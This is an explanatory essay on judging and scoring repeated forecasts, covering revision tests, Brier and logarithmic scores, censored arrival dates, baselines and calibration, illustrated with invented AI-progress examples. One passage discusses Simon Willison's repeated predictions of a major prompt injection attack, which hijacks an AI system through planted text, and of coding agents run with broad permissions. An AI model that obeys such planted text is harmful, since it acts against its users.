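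The median also doesn't have to stay the same on average. It moves to 7.6 years after the starting date if the first year is quiet, and to one year at most if there is a departure in that year. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives about 6.9 years, which is later than the original 6.6. The *mean* arrival date does stay the same on average. If departures count at the end of the year, the mean starts at ten years and moves to 11 after a quiet year or to one after a departure, and 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 is ten. A forecaster who wants to check date forecasts for drift should therefore record the mean, or the probability for a fixed date. The mean may be useless for AI milestones, though, because a small chance that something takes centuries can dominate it.

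A median date that moves later is therefore not by itself an error. One reader told AI Futures that a move from 2027 to 2031 was so drastic that it had reduced their trust in the group. It was reasonable to question the size of the move, since the passing of a few months can't by itself push a median back by years. But new evidence can justify one large revision, and the group has since moved its dates earlier again.

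A revision is unsound if it moves the date later by more than the passing of time accounts for and the forecaster can point to no new evidence or better method. It is also an error to repeat a narrow range after it has passed. A forecaster might give a constant 10% chance each year that Huang will leave. That forecast implies about a 5% chance that he stays for 28 years, so a long wait is only weak evidence against it. Another forecaster might have the same median but be 95% sure that Huang will leave within eight years. If Huang stays longer, an outcome this forecaster gave a one-in-twenty chance has occurred, and adding eight years to the same narrow range would ignore that.

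The best evidence of whether yearly revisions are sound comes from looking at many events together. A forecaster who gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% yearly chance should see about two of them happen in the first year. The chance that none happens in three years is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so a forecaster who has seen none by then should conclude that 10% is too high. The count has to include the events that did happen. AI forecasters tend to drop a milestone from their lists once a model reaches it, and a reader who looks only at the remaining milestones will see dates slipping even if the whole set of forecasts was sound.

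### Slow updating

The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether each revision of a forecast could be predicted from earlier revisions of the same forecast. If forecasters use what they already know, the correlation between each revision and the earlier ones should be zero.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, explain why past revisions shouldn't help to predict later ones. The error in any forecast is the sum of all the revisions still to come, because the last revision takes the forecast to the outcome. In the running example, the January 2028 forecast was 35% and the answer turned out to be yes, so the error was 65 points, the sum of the later revisions of 25, 20, 10 and 10. Past revisions are known when a forecast is made, so they shouldn't help to predict its error. One step before the end, that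 error is just the last revision, so past revisions shouldn't predict the last revision. One step earlier, the error is the sum of the last two revisions. Since past revisions shouldn't predict either that sum or the last revision, they shouldn't predict the second-to-last revision either. The same argument applies to each earlier revision, back to the first.

Slow updating breaks this pattern. Suppose news in 2026 justifies raising the typing question from 30% to 60%, and no more news comes for three years. A sound forecaster goes to 60% at once and stays there. A slow one might close half the remaining gap each January, going to 45%, 52.5% and then 56.25%. The revisions are 15, 7.5 and 3.75 points, and anyone who has seen one can predict the next. On a chart, the slow forecaster's smooth path looks more reasonable than the sound forecaster's sudden jump.

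Nordhaus found widespread slow updating in macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests. The tests were almost certainly not independent, since an oil shock affects all three kinds of forecast, but luck is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

Bakhshi and colleagues got a weaker result for British inflation. They used a Merrill Lynch survey of about 70 fund managers, who forecast inflation for the same December every month for two years. The average forecast was persistently too high for six of the seven Decembers. The researchers concluded that the managers were biased, but found no clear sign of slow updating. They also warned against reading much into one-sided errors about a single event, because one late shock can make every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction. If Congress passed a law in late 2031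 that guaranteed programmers' jobs, all six January forecasts for the typing question could turn out too high even if the forecasters had been careful.

#### One question gives only five pairs

A six-year question restated every January has six revisions, counting the final one to 0% or 100%, and so five pairs of successive revisions. In the running example, regressing each revision on the one before gives a slope of −0.36. Forcing the line through zero, where it should pass for a sound forecaster, gives a slope of +0.28. With five pairs, even the sign of the slope depends on whether the line is forced through zero, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

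*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) dealt with this shortage by pooling revisions across events. Ten six-year questions supply 50 pairs of revisions. If the pairs are independent, that gives about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. The same chance of detecting a correlation of −0.1 would require about 780 pairs, or more than 150 questions. Pooling ten questions can therefore reveal that a forecaster updates very slowly, but it is unlikely to detect a weak correlation between revisions.

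#### Overreaction, noise and averages

A forecaster can also react too strongly and then have to backtrack, which makes successive revisions negatively correlated. Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, found this overreaction among 72 forecasters in the Blue Chip survey of the US economy, using forecasts from 1985 to 2020. The effect was tiny. After a one-point revision, forecasters tended to reverse 0.02 points the next month for economic growth, 0.06 for inflation and 0.11 for unemployment.

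When they used the average of all the forecasters instead, the coefficients became strongly positive, between 0.40 and 0.61. This can happen if people pick up news at different times. Suppose one forecaster reads a report in November and immediately raises their forecast by 20 points, and another does the same in January. Neither is slow to act on what they read, but their average rises by 10 points in November and another 10 in January, so it would look sluggish under Nordhaus's test. The same could easily happen to LEAP's medians, so a steady drift in a panel's median doesn't show that any one panellist updates slowly.

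Clements suggested that negative correlation between successive revisions can also come from random errors in how forecasters read a stream of minor news, rather than from overreaction. A forecaster whose number is pure noise around a fixed 30% will show a correlation of −0.5, since a number that is too high this year will probably be lower next year. Forecasters need to know which problem they have, because averaging several attempts reduces noise, while overreaction calls for smaller changes. Answering the same questions twice within two weeks would help them tell which it is.

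An unchanged forecast is not evidence of neglect. In the Blue Chip data, 37% of the monthly revisions to growth forecasts were zero, partly because the survey rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Forecasts that people had just changed were no more accurate than the full set.

#### Testing a whole distribution

Wilkinson and Ferro object that Nordhaus's conditions can be checked but not strictly tested without extra assumptions about how revisions are distributed. Their own test suits forecasters who give a full distribution, and uses "synthetic" values drawn at random from the later forecast. Suppose this year's 10% point for the share of people typing code to order is 1%, and the median is 8%. If the rule holds, a value drawn at random from next year's distribution has a 10% chance of falling below 1% and a 50% chance of falling below 8%. Over many questions and years, such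 draws should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the earlier distributions. If they cluster at the low end, the forecaster keeps finding that the earlier distributions were too high.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for probabilities of yes-or-no events (*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, 2019). It compares how much a forecaster's mind has changed with how much the forecaster has learned. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*, and *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

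The proof takes two lines. If the forecast goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

When the forecaster chooses *p*, the first bracket on the right is a known number. The expected value of *q* is *p*, so the expected value of the whole expression is zero.

Two tosses of a fair coin can be used to check this. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

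For the running example, the sums are as follows.

| January | Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | | 0.2100 | |
| 2027 | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | −0.0375 |
| 2028 | 35% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.0200 |
| 2029 | 60% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 | −0.0125 |
| 2030 | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.0800 |
| 2031 | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.0700 |
| 2032 | yes (100%) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0900 |
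| Total | | 0.155 | | 0.210 |

Movement was 0.155 and the reduction was 0.21, so movement was about a quarter less than the average for a sound forecaster. On average, too little movement suggests that a forecaster underreacts to news or sticks to an early opinion, while too much suggests that they overreact or forget old evidence when new evidence arrives.

The test can detect a fault that a calibration check misses. Suppose a forecaster interprets each year's survey correctly but ignores all the earlier ones. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance will happen, so the forecaster is well calibrated. But the forecasts will move up and down each year without getting closer to certainty, so movement will far exceed the fall in uncertainty.

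#### Why one path proves nothing

The equality holds only on average, and a single path can be far from it. If Huang stays at Nvidia for all six years, a forecaster who correctly gave him a 10% chance of leaving each year will have a total movement of 0.04, against a reduction of 0.25. If he leaves in the sixth year, the movement will be 0.84. A forecaster using a correct method could therefore seem to underreact to news in the first case and overreact in the second.

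Augenblick and Rabin showed that a lack of movement on a single question can never prove a forecaster unsound, because some honest processes, like this one, usually produce long runs of small changes. Large movement can prove it in principle. By their formula, a sound forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.5. To exceed that in six yearly revisions, the forecaster would have to swing by about 64 points every January. They think the true limits are roughly half those the formula gives, but even then the swings would have to exceed 40 points a year.

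Their main test pools single revisions from many questions to check whether average movement differs from the average fall in uncertainty. Based on simulations, they suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 30% contributes 0.21 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 15 questions. That is only the minimum for the test's statistics to be reliable, and detecting a moderate fault takes many more. The table gives the chance of detecting each of three kinds of simulated forecaster, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

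| Simulated fault | 10 questions | 30 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives news 85% of its proper weight | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Gives news 120% of its proper weight | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Exaggerates what they already believed by 20% | 38% | 76% | 100% |

A test of the correlation between successive revisions did worse on all three. With 100 questions, it detected only 14% of the forecasters who gave news too little weight. The most basic version also wrongly rejected sound forecasters 67% of the time, because changes in a probability get smaller as it nears 0% or 100%. Anyone who applies Nordhaus's test to probabilities needs a version that allows for this.

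A forecaster who adds ten six-year questions every January will have a hundred in 2035, and the last will resolve in 2041. The forecaster can start the movement test earlier, because it works on single revisions and doesn't require the outcomes. But the simulated forecasters could revise up to 100 times on each question, so these percentages are only a rough guide for someone who revises once a year.

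Questions about AI also aren't independent. A single METR report of faster progress could move the forecasts for most of them in the same direction, so a hundred such questions may provide no more information than twenty unrelated ones. Including questions on other subjects helps. Willison's predictions for 2026, for example, included an outstanding breeding season for New Zealand's kākāpō parrots, which doesn't depend on the AI industry.

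#### What the test has found

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and updated their probabilities as often as they liked. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. This excess movement seemed to be a personal habit, since among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the excess in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with the excess in the second half. A regular forecaster might therefore learn something from their own ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, even before there is enough data for a formal test.

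Noise in the forecasts inflates the ratio. If a forecaster's numbers vary randomly by about five points, each revision adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to expected movement. Six revisions add 0.03, which is 14% of the running example's 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain their 20% only if it had a standard deviation of 13 points for forecasts near 50%, which they considered implausibly large.

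Whether people revise too much or too little seems to depend on how informative the news is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones, and they treated the very weakest clues as if they were twice as strong. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at clues that should have moved people from 50% to about 64%. Prices in sports-betting and stock-option markets followed a similar pattern, moving too much when the result was a long way off and too little near the end.

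If six-year forecasters also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, they will revise too much in the early years, when a new model or benchmark is only a faint clue about 2032, and too little near the end, when a survey result is nearly decisive. The two errors could cancel out in a single average, so it is worth testing the first three revisions separately from the last three. But the evidence for this pattern comes from laboratory experiments, sports matches and financial options, and nobody has shown that it applies to forecasts made years ahead.

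None of these tests can detect a bad starting forecast. In the simulations, forecasters who started at 60% instead of the correct 50%, but then responded correctly to all news, triggered the movement test no more often than sound forecasters did. The test also gives no weight to revisions from exactly 50%, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero. A forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% is making a mistake that only a check on the average revision would reveal.

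### Predicting the same thing every six months

All these tests apply to repeated forecasts of one event. Willison's six-monthly warnings of a major prompt injection attack, which hijacks an AI system through planted text, are a different case. In the summer of 2025 he said on *AI's Security Crisis*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, that he was "very confident" of a headline-grabbing breach within six months. That December, Willison (2025) worried about whether anyone would take the danger seriously without a headline-grabbing case that caused real economic harm. In January 2026 he predicted that coding agent security would suffer a "Challenger disaster", named after the space shuttle lost in 1986, within a year. He admitted that none of his earlier warnings had come true.

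These are rolling forecasts, so the rule about expected revisions doesn't apply, and a judge should score each round separately. Willison's summer 2025 prediction counts as a miss if no such attack came within six months, even if one comes in 2027.

The misses should also lower the next forecast. Willison gave no probabilities, so suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views, one that a major attack has a 50% chance of happening in any six months and the other that the chance is 10%. The forecaster then starts at 30%.

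| Quiet half-years so far | Weight on the 50% view | Forecast for the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 9% | 13% |

A half-year without an attack has a 50% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second, so each one shifts weight to the second. If an attack had come in the first six months, the forecast for the next six would have risen to 43%. The average of the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their chances, equals the original 30% (0.3 × 43% + 0.7 × 24%). Anyone who would raise their forecast after an attack therefore has to lower it after a quiet spell. The forecaster with the constant 10% for Huang, by contrast, was certain of the rate and so had nothing to learn about it from a quiet year.

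Willison has a serious reason for not lowering his forecast. He cites an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about the "normalization of deviance", the habit of treating an unsafe practice as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Willison says that he and many others let coding agents do almost anything on their computers and feel safer each time nothing bad happens. If more people run agents this way every month, the danger could be growing even while there are no incidents.

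The forecast should account for both the quiet record and the growth in careless use. Suppose that after four quiet half-years twice as many people are running agents carelessly, and that six months now carries as much risk as a year did before. The chance of an attack in the next six months is then 75% on the first view and 19% on the second. Weighting the views at 9% and 91% gives 24%, up from 13% but still below the original 30%. The forecaster has to be able to measure the growth in careless use, or it can be used to justify repeating the same number after every miss. Willison also changed the terms of his prediction in January. It now covers a full year and only coding agents, so an attack on an AI email assistant would no longer fulfill it.

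Six-year forecasts made every January overlap, so they aren't separate trials, as six-month forecasts made every six months would be. The windows that open in January 2026 and January 2027 share five years, and a single event in 2029 could fulfil both forecasts. Bakhshi and colleagues warn that overlapping forecasts will have related errors even if the forecaster does everything right. Ten yearly forecasts, made from January 2026 to January 2035, cover only 15 years in total, equivalent to two and a half separate six-year windows. Ten misses in a row would therefore be much weaker evidence against the forecaster than ten misses in separate windows.

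## Scoring forecasts when their dates arrive

In the invented history, the typing question resolves yes in January 2032. Anyone can now score each of the six forecasts against the outcome, including the opening 30%, which the revision tests couldn't measure.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* of a single forecast is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% for something that happened gets (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. A perfect forecast gets 0, the worst possible gets 1, and 50% always gets 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and lower is again better. The 30% forecast gets −ln(0.3), or 1.20, and 50% always gets 0.69.

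Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Many natural-looking scores don't have this property. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, gives the example of awarding points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and earns 0.72 points on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80, and saying 0% earns the most.

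To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *x*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *x* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 10% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. The expected logarithmic score is −*p* ln(*x*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*). Its slope is −*p*/*x* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which is zero only at *x* = *p*, where the expected score is lowest.

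Here are both scores for the running example.

| January | Years left | Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
| 2027 | 5 | 45% | 0.3025 | 0.799 |
| 2028 | 4 | 35% | 0.4225 | 1.050 |
| 2029 | 3 | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| 2030 | 2 | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.223 |
| 2031 | 1 | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.105 |
| Average | | | 0.2375 | 0.649 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, but a forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which later successes can't offset. Metaculus therefore limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

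The Brier and logarithmic scores can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose nine out of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 99% every time gets a slightly better average Brier score than one who said 80% every time (0.098 against 0.100), but a much worse average logarithmic score (0.47 against 0.36). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper scores can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. A forecaster should therefore choose the score when writing the question. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always reporting the logarithmic score, because it has a direct meaning in terms of probability.

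Readers comparing published Brier scores should also check which version was used. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The running example averages 0.475 on that scale, which a reader used to the modern 0 to 1 version would mistake for a very poor score.

### What the average rewards

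The running example's average Brier score is 0.2375, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every January. The later forecasts were much better than the early ones, though. The first three average 0.405 and the last three average 0.07.

Giving every January the same weight mostly rewards moving early in the right direction. If the forecaster had reached 60% in January 2028 instead of a year later, the average score would have fallen by 0.044. Saying 99% instead of 90% in January 2031 would have lowered it by less than 0.002. The average is useful to a reader who wants to know how accurate the forecast was on a typical day over the six years, but someone choosing a career can't use it to judge how far to trust a forecast made six years ahead.

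Forecasters should therefore also report scores by horizon. They can average the scores of all the six-year forecasts, then those of all the five-year forecasts, and so on, with each question appearing once in each group. Scores for the long horizons accumulate slowly. In 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site for which it could score a forecast from five years before the question resolved.

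Averages also mislead when people start at different times. Someone who joined in January 2029 and copied the last three forecasts would average 0.07. Metaculus gives people the score for pure chance until they make a forecast. On the Brier scale that means 0.25 for each missing January, which brings the late starter's average to 0.16. This is still better than the running example's 0.2375, because the first three forecasts in that example scored worse than the 0.25 given for a missing forecast.

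#### Questions that can end early

The typing question can't resolve before January 2032, but many others can. The invented forecaster gives Jensen Huang a 10% chance each year of handing over Nvidia. If Huang leaves during 2026, the question closes after a single forecast, and a judge who averages only the forecasts made would give that one full weight. If he stays to the end, the same forecast has a weight of one sixth. The January 2026 forecast therefore counts far more, on average, when the answer is yes. The forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 71% that January, although the honest figure is 47%.

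The remedy is to fix the weights in advance. If Huang leaves in 2026, the judge enters a Brier score of zero for each of the five remaining Januaries and still divides by six, even though the forecaster made only one forecast. Forecasters then once again get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

### Scoring quantities and arrival dates

A forecast that gives a whole distribution for the share of people typing code to order needs a score that uses all of it. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for "the share will be at or below *x*" over every possible threshold *x*. It is the integral of (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² over all *x*, where *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the share will be at or below *x*, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the actual share *y* was at or below *x* and 0 otherwise.

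As an invented example, suppose the forecaster gives equal chances to shares of 2%, 8% and 20%, and the outcome is 3%.

| Thresholds | Probability at or below | Outcome at or below? | Squared error | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1/3 | No | 1/9 | 1 point | 0.11 |
| 3% to 8% | 1/3 | Yes | 4/9 | 5 points | 2.22 |
| 8% to 20% | 2/3 | Yes | 1/9 | 12 points | 1.33 |

The total is 3.7 percentage points. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of just 8% would have scored 5. Lower scores are better, so including uncertainty improved the score here.

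Because the CRPS is measured in the units of the forecast, its ranking of forecasts can depend on the units chosen for anything that grows exponentially. Suppose two people forecast METR time horizons of 10 and 35 hours, and the result is 20. The lower forecast is closer in hours, missing by 10 rather than 15, but the higher one is closer in doublings, missing by 0.8 rather than 1. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking in either unit. Doublings make more sense for METR time horizons and revenue, but the forecaster has to specify them beforehand.

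*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* also criticises the CRPS for favouring outcomes near the middle of a forecast, even if the forecaster thought them unlikely. For example, a forecaster might think the share will be either 2% or 60%, depending on whether Congress protects programmers' jobs, and give each a 50% chance. An outcome of 30%, which the forecaster had ruled out, would get the same CRPS as an outcome of 2%, but its logarithmic score would be infinitely bad. Anyone whose forecast has two separate peaks should report both scores.

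#### Events that haven't happened yet

Forecasts of arrival dates can be scored the same way, with dates as the thresholds. The first invented forecaster gave chances of 1%, 4%, 11%, 21%, 32% and 42% that the share would drop below 5% by each January from 2027 to 2032. With one survey a year, the CRPS is the sum of six Brier scores. If the share first drops below 5% in January 2032, the sum is 0.50. If it first does so in January 2029, the sum is 2.22, because the forecaster is badly wrong for each of the four years from 2029 to 2032.

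If the share is still above 5% in January 2032, nobody knows the arrival date, and it may never come. A scorecard that leaves such cases out until they resolve, and so covers only the milestones AI has already reached, will favor whoever expected everything early. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times. Two imaginary forecasters had the same information, but one described the failure times correctly and the other always expected failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the second forecaster scored 0.24 and the first 0.32, where lower is better.

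The sound method is to cut off both the forecast and the outcome at the last date covered. The judge adds up the Brier scores up to January 2032 and ignores any forecast for later years. If the event hasn't happened, the first invented forecaster gets 0.34. When Taggart and colleagues scored all their products this way with a cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster did better, by 0.23 to 0.28. The method also works for events that may never happen.

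A median arrival date can be scored with the same cut-off. Medians of 2034 and 2060 both count as "2032 or later", so if the event hasn't happened by January 2032, neither forecaster has an error and nobody can yet say which is better. A mean arrival date can't be scored this way, because two forecasts can agree about every year up to 2032 and still have means centuries apart if they differ about the distant future.

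*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) bases the logarithmic score on the probability that the forecaster gave to the event not having happened by the cut-off. In the example, that probability was 58%, which gives a score of 0.54. The paper also covers cases where observation stops at a different time for each question, but only if the stopping time reveals nothing more about when the event will happen. AI benchmarks often break that condition, because owners retire a benchmark when models have nearly solved it.

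### Baselines

Whether a score of 0.2375 is good depends on what a simple baseline method would have scored. If one in ten events of some kind happens, someone who always forecasts 10% will average 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. The baseline forecasts must therefore cover the same questions and dates as the forecaster's.

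**No change** is the simplest baseline. For a quantity, it means repeating the latest figure, which can be hard to beat over a short period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, started at 72% and was about 80% at the end of 2025. Some forecasters expected about 90%, so "no change" would have been slightly closer. Over six years it will usually be less accurate than forecasters on capabilities, but it may do well on slow-moving figures such as employment.

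**Trend extrapolation** needs a rule written down in advance, because a forecaster who picks the trend afterwards can always find one that did badly. The first two surveys in the running example found shares of 28% and 17%. The share would drop below 5% before January 2032 if it kept falling either by 11 points a year or by the same proportion each year. A rule that converted that projection into a 75% probability in January 2029 would have scored 0.06 that year, compared with 0.16 for the forecaster's 60%.

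**The crowd's forecast** is usually the hardest to beat. Metaculus uses the median of its participants' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and says this does better than most individual participants because it is less noisy and updates more often. Many of the site's tournaments hide the median at first so that people can't copy it. Anyone working alone can do something similar each January by writing down their own forecast and then asking ten colleagues for theirs.

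The table gives average Brier scores for the running example. The colleagues' medians (40%, 50%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%) are also invented. The last column assumes the same forecasts, but with a late surprise that made the answer no.

| Method | Question resolves yes | Question resolves no |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | 0.238 | 0.371 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Never revising the first 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
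| Median of ten colleagues | 0.172 | 0.422 |

One late event would reverse the ranking, so a comparison on a single question mostly reveals who happened to lean towards the answer.

Forecasters often express the comparison as a *skill score*. For the Brier score, this is one minus the forecaster's average divided by the baseline's, so the running example has a skill of 5% against always saying 50%. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the Brier score, the benefit from shading a forecast away from one's true belief becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a forecaster with a handful of questions should report the plain difference between the two averages.

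Telling good forecasters apart takes many questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, found in simulations that 50 rounds were more than enough to distinguish its agents from random guessing. Distinguishing them from the market consensus would have taken between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions, because the differences were small. A forecaster who adds ten questions a year won't reach even the lower figure in a lifetime. They can realistically find out whether they beat a forecast of "no change", but probably not whether they are slightly better than an informed crowd.

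### Calibration tables

A *calibration table* groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often the events happened. This example uses invented data for 100 different questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Expected to happen | Happened | Standard error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 3 (15%) | 7 points |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 8 (40%) | 10 points |
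| 50% | 20 | 10 | 9 (45%) | 11 points |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 11 (55%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 16 (80%) | 7 points |

The forecaster looks overconfident, because unlikely events happened more often than forecast and likely ones less often, but no single row is enough to prove it. If 20 independent events each have a 70% chance, the standard error of the share that happens is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 11 or fewer of them happen about one time in nine. Cutting the standard error to about 5 points would take 80 questions in that row alone.

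Good calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives 30% to every question in a field where 30% of events happen will be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts won't show which events are more likely. In his 1950 paper, Brier included an early calibration table, for 85 forecasts of rain, and noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% and 100%. A well-calibrated forecaster can improve their Brier score only by using more extreme probabilities that still match how often the events happen.

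#### Forty questions that are worth three

The standard errors above are valid only if the questions are independent, but the outcomes of questions about AI tend to be correlated. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of 40 milestones has a 95% chance of happening if it is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow. The right forecast for each milestone is then 70%, so a calibration table would show 28 as the expected number. But about 38 will happen if progress is fast and about 18 if it is slow, and the total will almost certainly not be 28. The forecaster will look much too cautious or much too confident, even though 70% was the right forecast.

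Any two of these milestones have a correlation of about 0.3. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a study of esports tournaments, gives the formula for how many independent trials a correlated set is worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of trials and *ρ* is the correlation between each pair. For 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 40 / 12.7, or about three. The standard error for a 70% forecast is then 26 points instead of 7. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 3.3 here. Questions on other subjects help, as they do with the revision tests, and so do questions with dates in different periods.

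Nobody knows the true correlation between AI questions, and most published comparisons assume it is zero. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests how well AI systems forecast, acknowledges that correlated questions could make its results look more certain than they are. Its questions come from many fields, which should reduce the problem. In a tournament, Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges to be highly correlated.

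Restating one question every year is the extreme case. The six forecasts in the running example would add six entries to a calibration table, all marked "happened", though there was only one outcome. Ten questions restated for six years would give 60 entries but only ten outcomes. With a separate table for each horizon, each outcome appears only once per table.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is more precise than judging either alone, because a surprise that hurts one's score usually hurts the other's. *ForecastBench* gives the example of two models whose scores might vary widely from question to question, even though one always beats the other by the same small amount.

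### Why hit rates mislead

Most people who grade old predictions don't have probabilities to score, so they count how many came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this more carefully than most. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Its authors don't edit the predictions after publication, and they give a reason for every verdict. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial successes get half credit.

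Neither figure shows whether the authors are good forecasters. The report says that most of its predictions are for unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the events had a 25% chance on average, but poor if they had a 60% chance. Judging a hit rate therefore requires an advance estimate of how difficult the predictions were, and two such estimates exist, each for a single year. In late 2020, 31 people on Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) gave a median of about four. Five of the eight predictions were judged true, so the authors did slightly better than outsiders expected. For the ten predictions from 2025, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* reported an estimate by the AI model GPT-5-Pro that 3.1 would come true. The authors later counted two hits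 and five partial successes, which is below the estimate if only full hits count, but above it, at 4.5, if partial successes get half credit.

Partial credit raises the result for 2025 from 20% to 45%, because five of that year's ten verdicts were partial successes, compared with eight of the 59 before. One of the five was a prediction that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. The authors graded it before the November vote because their report was due, and called it a partial success because the effect on the results was still unknown. They should have left it open, but they then included it on a page called *The Calls We Got Right*.

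A hit rate would discard most of the information in the forecasts' probabilities. Counting a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50% is a proper score but not a *strictly* proper one, because reporting an honest probability scores no better on average than some other answers. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this kind of score can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. Forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit if the event happens and the same blame if it doesn't. The running example would get three hits out of six.

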